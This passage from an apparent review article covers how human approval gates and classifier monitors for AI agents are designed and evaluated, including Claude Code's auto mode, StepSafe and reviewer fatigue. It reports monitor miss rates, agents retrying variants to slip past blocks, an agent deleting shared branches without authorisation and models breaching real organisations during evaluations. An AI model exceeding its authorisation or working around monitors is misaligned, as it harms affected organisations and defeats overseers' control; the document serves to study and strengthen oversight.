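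Novelty is the better trigger when conditions are changing, or when nobody can list the possible harms in advance. It will produce some unnecessary calls, since an agent may cope well with a new situation. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes this point when comparing three signals for switching to a safer policy: novelty in the recent states, uncertainty about the policy and uncertainty about the value. Uncertainty about the policy or value can also reveal a poorly trained agent in familiar conditions, which a novelty detector would miss.

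Many real deployments need both the criticality and novelty triggers. A low criticality score should not cancel a call triggered by novelty, because action values are least trustworthy in unfamiliar states and the low score is therefore poor evidence of safety. A gate like ThriftyDAgger's, which calls a supervisor when either score is high, avoids this problem but makes more calls. If each trigger flags 100 of 10,000 steps and both flag 20 of the same steps, that gate makes 180 calls. A gate that requires both scores to be high makes only 20, which would reduce the load on overworked supervisors but miss the unfamiliar states with low criticality scores.

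A designer who has to reduce the number of calls can estimate the stakes from measures such as the machine's speed and its distance from the nearest person, instead of from the agent's values. If the robot is moving at walking pace through an empty car park, the review of a strange object can wait. In the formula for the benefit of a review, a cautious figure from outside the agent replaces the unreliable estimate of the loss.

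Designers also need to reserve some of the intervention budget for changes in conditions. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a pilot in which an agent with a limited number of requests for advice used nearly all of them before the environment changed. It made only 1.0 to 1.6 requests on average after the change, too few to tell which of the tested methods adapted best.

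## Choosing which actions of language-model agents a person reviews

A language-model agent acts by calling tools to run commands, edit files, send messages and make payments. The scores built for games and robots are hard to apply to it. Its state is the whole text of the session so far, and its actions can be any piece of text, so there is no fixed list of actions from which to pick the best and worst. It also usually has no action values. Few of its environments can be reset, so after an agent has emailed a customer, nobody can go back and see what would have happened without the email.

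Developers therefore mostly use the type of action to decide when to ask a person. Payments, deletions, outgoing messages and deployments need approval because they are hard to undo, rather than because of any measured effect on the outcome.

### Approval by type of action

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026. Fifteen asked the user to approve individual actions while the agent was running. Sixteen let the user set boundaries, such as which folders the agent could access, and 14 let the user write rules for the agent. None used a second model to check each action against what the user wanted.

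The coding agent Claude Code originally used the strictest form of approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it asked before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Wang and colleagues note that one request to restructure a program's login code can trigger dozens of these prompts.

Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Claude Code's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user chose otherwise. A classifier now makes most of the decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps:

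1. The agent proposes an action.
2. If the action only reads or searches, it runs at once. So does an edit to a file inside the project, because version control lets people review the change.
3. Anything else, such as a shell command or a web request, goes to the classifier, which is itself a language model. It gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the action again, this time with step-by-step reasoning.
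5. If it still objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system turns to the person.

The classifier has more than 20 rules for blocking actions, including those that destroy data or send it out, weaken security, run code from unknown sources, or interfere with shared systems. It also checks whether the user authorised the action. In one incident Anthropic logged, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only local copies. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved.

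An action's type is a rough substitute for its criticality. The same type, deletion, covers removing a temporary file and removing the only copy of a customer database. An edit inside the project skips the classifier even if it puts a wrong dose into a hospital's prescribing software. Version control can restore the old file, but only after somebody notices the error.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second check reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two checks together could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session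 as the user's consent.

With a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, the classifier has about a 33% chance of blocking at least one of 100 harmless actions. This is tolerable because the agent usually finds another way without involving the person. But retries also give an agent more chances to get a dangerous action through. If it tried three variants of the same action and the classifier missed each one independently 17% of the time, at least one would get through in 43% of cases. Anthropic tells the agent not to work around a block, and the limit of three consecutive blocks is a safeguard in case it does.

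### Approving one thing and running another

Choosing which actions to review helps only if the agent then does what the reviewer approved. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes a change to a program and holds the password that merges it. After a person reads the change and clicks "approve", the agent could merge a later version. It could also merge without any approval. The permission prompts in Claude Code, Cursor and ChatGPT Workspace stop an action before it runs, but leave no record that a later step could check. GitHub's controls tie an approval to a particular version of the change, but not to the evidence that the reviewer saw.

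Their remedy is to give the password to a small separate program instead of the agent. Before it carries out an irreversible action, the program checks four things:

- The route that the workflow took to this action included the required approval.
- The approval was given under the rules now in force for this task.
- The item is identical to the one approved.
- If the system is reusing an old approval, the circumstances match and the reviewer's authority is still valid.

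Bindschaedler and colleagues tested whether they could reconstruct such records from 271,035 past decisions in code review, translation and writing assistance. They did not run the design in a live product, so the tests show that it is feasible but not that it prevents harm. The design also leaves the choice of actions to the designer, who must declare in advance which ones are irreversible.

### A false belief about the environment

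On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The test environment was not closed, so actions that would otherwise have been harmless were harmful.

A criticality score based on the agent's predictions would fail in such a case, because every action looks routine to an agent that believes it can't affect anything outside the test. A human reviewer with the same belief would probably approve the actions too. An agent that assumes a shared resource is reserved for testing makes a milder form of this error, which Anthropic's account of auto mode lists among its "honest mistakes".

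The gate therefore needs facts about the environment from a source other than the agent. Auto mode now checks whether the destination of a code upload is public or private, because an upload that is routine to a private destination can be a leak to a public one. The equivalent for an evaluation is to verify, before it starts, that the test system cannot reach the outside world. One such check may prevent more harm than reviewing each action, because all those reviews depend on the belief it corrects.

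### How few turns matter

Approval by type does not account for how many of an agent's turns affect the result, which matters for the reviewer's workload. Two papers on training language-model agents define this number precisely. Neither is about oversight, so applying them to reviewers is an inference.

Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, call a state routine if every action the agent might take there leads to the same distribution of final rewards. All other states are critical. The *decision density* is the share of turns that are critical:

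ρ = expected number of critical states ÷ number of turns

When a coding agent decides which part of a program contains a bug, that turn is critical. But once it has decided to look at the failed tests, its chance of success is nearly the same whether it runs all of them, runs one or opens a saved log.

Pernot and Retault's definition compares whole distributions, not only averages, which would be useful for safety. Suppose one action always earns 0.5 and another earns 0 or 1 with equal probability. Their action values are the same, so the gap between best and worst is zero, but the state is critical under this definition. However, the definition covers only actions that the agent might take, so, like Shen and colleagues' measure, it would not flag a state where the agent always makes the same mistake.

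Pernot and Retault study the noise that routine turns add to training. A common method gives every turn in a session the same credit or blame, based on the final result. An alternative judges each turn separately. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the second method's advantage in signal-to-noise ratio grows in proportion to 1/√ρ.

They tested this in an artificial maze of doors, where they could set the density of critical turns exactly. When every turn was critical, separate judgements gave a signal-to-noise ratio 2.3 times as high as shared credit did. When one turn in 51 was critical, the ratio was 17.4 times as high. The advantage grew by a factor of 7.6, close to the predicted √51, or about 7.1. The effect on training time was smaller. The two methods needed about the same number of training steps at the highest density, and shared credit needed about twice as many at the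 lowest.

The figure of one in 51 was a setting of the experiment. Pernot and Retault point out that nobody has measured the decision density of real language-model agents. The nearest evidence comes from Shen and colleagues' search agents, whose choice of action barely affected the result in more than half the states. If an agent's decision density were 2%, a session of 200 turns would contain about four decisions worth reviewing, and a gate that requested 60 reviews would waste most of them.

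### Separating the choice from the luck that follows

To measure the density, one would have to tell whether a result depended on the agent's choice or on later events. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, developed a way to do this for agents that use tools over several turns. A state is critical in their sense, meaning worth training on, if it meets three conditions:

- **Action-sufficiency.** The reward given for the action captures how the action affects success at the whole task.
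- **Headroom.** Some action would do better on average than a reference model does.
- **Trainability.** The actions that the agent itself tries differ in their average reward.

For the third condition they freeze the conversation at one point, sample several actions, and continue several times from each. This splits the variation in reward into two parts:

variance of reward = variance between the actions' averages + average variance within each action

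In a hypothetical example, an agent succeeds half the time at each of two turns. At the first turn, one action always succeeds and the other always fails. At the second, either action succeeds half the time, depending on what happens later. The variance of the reward is 0.25 at both turns, but the choice of action accounts for all of it at the first and none of it at the second. A rule that selects turns only because their results are mixed would select both.

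Chen and colleagues tested the method with a Gemma model on two kinds of task. In one, a tool that the agent needs is missing until the next turn. In the other, the tool is there but the user has not yet supplied a necessary detail. Either way there are two turns to train: the one before the missing item arrives, when the agent should wait, and the one after, when it should act. The method picked the turn with the higher variance between actions, and the researchers then trained each turn separately:

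| Missing item | Turn trained | Variance between actions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | After it arrives (picked) | 0.0267 | 14.0% | 28.3% |
| Tool | Before it arrives | 0.0103 | 14.0% | 9.5% |
| Detail | Before it arrives (picked) | 0.0361 | 43.5% | 47.3% |
| Detail | After it arrives | 0.0000 | 43.5% | 44.5% |

The method picked the better turn both times. The result for the missing tool is convincing, since accuracy doubled with the turn it picked and fell with the other. The result for the missing detail is less convincing, since the two turns differ by under three percentage points on a 200-question test. The figures for the turns not picked come from single training runs.

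The researchers trained a second model, Nemotron, on the turn before the missing tool arrived instead of the turn after, and accuracy rose by 4.4 points. The turns that matter may therefore differ between models on the same task, as critical states differ between policies.

The conditions would need to change before anyone used them to choose which actions a person reviews. The trainability test, too, misses a mistake that the agent always makes. A version for oversight could keep the nested sampling but draw some of the actions from another model or a person. It would also need a reward that measures harm and a simulated environment for repeating the continuations.

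### When to step in

The risk of a dangerous action is often visible some time before the agent acts. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to intervene during that time. Before each action, the monitor chooses whether to let the agent continue, ask for clarification or stop the agent.

The training data mark three points in each unsafe session: the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that breaks a rule, and the last step at which somebody could still prevent the harm. Suppose an agent is to send a report to the finance department. Reading customer records is part of the job. At step 6 it enters an address outside the company as the recipient, and at step 8 it sends the report. The risk is visible from step 6, and step 8 is both the violation and the last chance to prevent it. Training scores the monitor's decisions as follows:

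| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible risk | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Risk visible, no violation yet | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Violation, harm still some steps away | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the violation and the last chance | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last chance to prevent the harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

In the example, the monitor should let the agent read the records, ask about the address at step 6 or 7, and stop the agent at step 8 if nobody has answered. Stopping it at step 2 because the records are private would block legitimate work. This schedule is based on the assumption that asking at the last step is useless, which is realistic if the answer would come too late. If an agent can safely wait for a reply, asking then would work as well as stopping it.

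Gu and colleagues tested two sizes of their monitor, StepSafe, on 4,033 recorded sessions from five benchmarks. The smaller one failed to intervene in time in 27.6% of unsafe sessions and interrupted 20% of safe ones. The larger one missed fewer unsafe sessions (21.7%) but interrupted more safe ones (25%). Some earlier monitors missed far fewer unsafe sessions, but only because they flagged most sessions. ShieldAgent, for example, missed 4.7% of unsafe sessions and interrupted 65% of safe ones. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better than both sizes of StepSafe, missing 18.0% of unsafe sessions and interrupting 17.5% of safe ones.

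These benchmarks contain a large share of unsafe sessions, and ordinary work presumably contains few. Suppose 10 sessions in 1,000 are unsafe. At its benchmark rates, the smaller monitor would catch about seven of them and interrupt 198 of the safe ones, or roughly 27 false alarms for each unsafe session caught. That many false alarms would be a heavy load for a human reviewer, but less of a problem if the alarm only makes the agent reconsider.

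The evidence on timing is less certain. In 1,260 unsafe sessions with at least one action before the harm, the larger monitor first stepped in at the last chance in 29.3%, earlier in about 60%, and too late or never in 10.9%. An early intervention may be a well-timed question or a false alarm that happened to fall in an unsafe session, and these figures do not separate the two. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote the step labels for the training data, so the monitor partly learned to reproduce that model's labels of when the danger became visible. The sessions were also recordings, so they don't show what the agents would have done after being stopped.

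### The reviewer as a limited resource

An approval gate can trigger at the right moment and still fail if the person approves without looking. Anthropic's first account of auto mode reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high rate doesn't by itself show that users approve without looking, because most of the requests were probably harmless. But 62% of users have at some time bypassed the prompts or told the system to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with no permission checks.

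To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, who did not know what it measured. At some point in each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

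Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in a test environment where none of their own code was at risk. Developers who could lose their own work might be more careful. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because sessions with more than 50 prompts may also have differed from short ones in other ways. Still, the measurements come from real people, not simulated reviewers, and small differences in care could not close the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

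The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so a person who kept reviewing every prompt in the same way would have added almost nothing to the classifier. The study did not test whether the same person would do better with two prompts a day than with 50 an hour.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled how a reviewer's fatigue should affect the number of requests. In this model, the reviewer catches every dangerous action until reaching a capacity of C reviews, and then gets steadily worse:

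reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − C))

for any number of reviews above C. With a capacity of 25, reliability falls to 60% after 45 reviews and to its minimum of 20% after 65. Turan applied this to 125 coding-agent actions that a language model had scored for risk, and varied the share that went to the reviewer:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything goes to review |
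|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety first improves and then declines as the reviewer gets more requests. The gate lets dangerous actions through without review if it sends too few requests, but a reviewer who gets too many tires and misses them. Turan says this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about people. The best shares of actions to send for review would also not carry over to ordinary work, because Turan had labelled two thirds of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking.

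Results from Anthropic's testers suggest that the model assumes too good a reviewer. Even early in a session, the testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands, which is less than the model's reviewer catches when exhausted. The measured decline is enough to produce Turan's effect in some cases, so that more requests lead to fewer catches. Suppose a session contains ten dangerous actions. One gate sends the person 20 requests, which include six of the dangerous actions, and the person catches 17% of those, or about one. Another gate sends 200 requests, which include all ten, spread evenly. If the person catches 17% in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, the expected number caught is 0.8. The second gate catches slightly fewer with ten times as many requests, but both let about nine through, so changing the number of requests is not enough.

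Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three different reviewers. The cautious one rated 45 actions as safe and the pragmatic one 87. Overall agreement was moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). People might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers, but it would help a company that relies on several reviewers to decide what they should reject before tuning the gate.

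People look more closely at some requests than at others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual actions. Many of the rejected plans probably conflict with users' preferences rather than raise safety concerns. But a plan sets the direction for many later turns, so it is a likely place for the few critical decisions that Pernot and Retault describe, and users see it before the stream of prompts begins. A plan cannot show everything the agent will do, so irreversible actions still need a check when they come up.

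Experienced users seem to have chosen to approve fewer individual steps. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that they let the agent work longer without approval but interrupt it more often when something looks unusual. Like the human-gated systems in robotics, this approach works only if the person is watching at the right time.

Handing routine checks to a classifier saves reviewers' attention, but the classifier then needs oversight too. In the Singapore Consensus on research priorities for AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) name human oversight as one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents, alongside limits on what an agent can access and the ability to interrupt it. They also warn that as developers use AI to oversee AI, people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. Anthropic still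 recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. A reviewer could also check a random sample of the actions the classifier lets through, as with the unflagged steps of any other agent, giving priority to irreversible ones.
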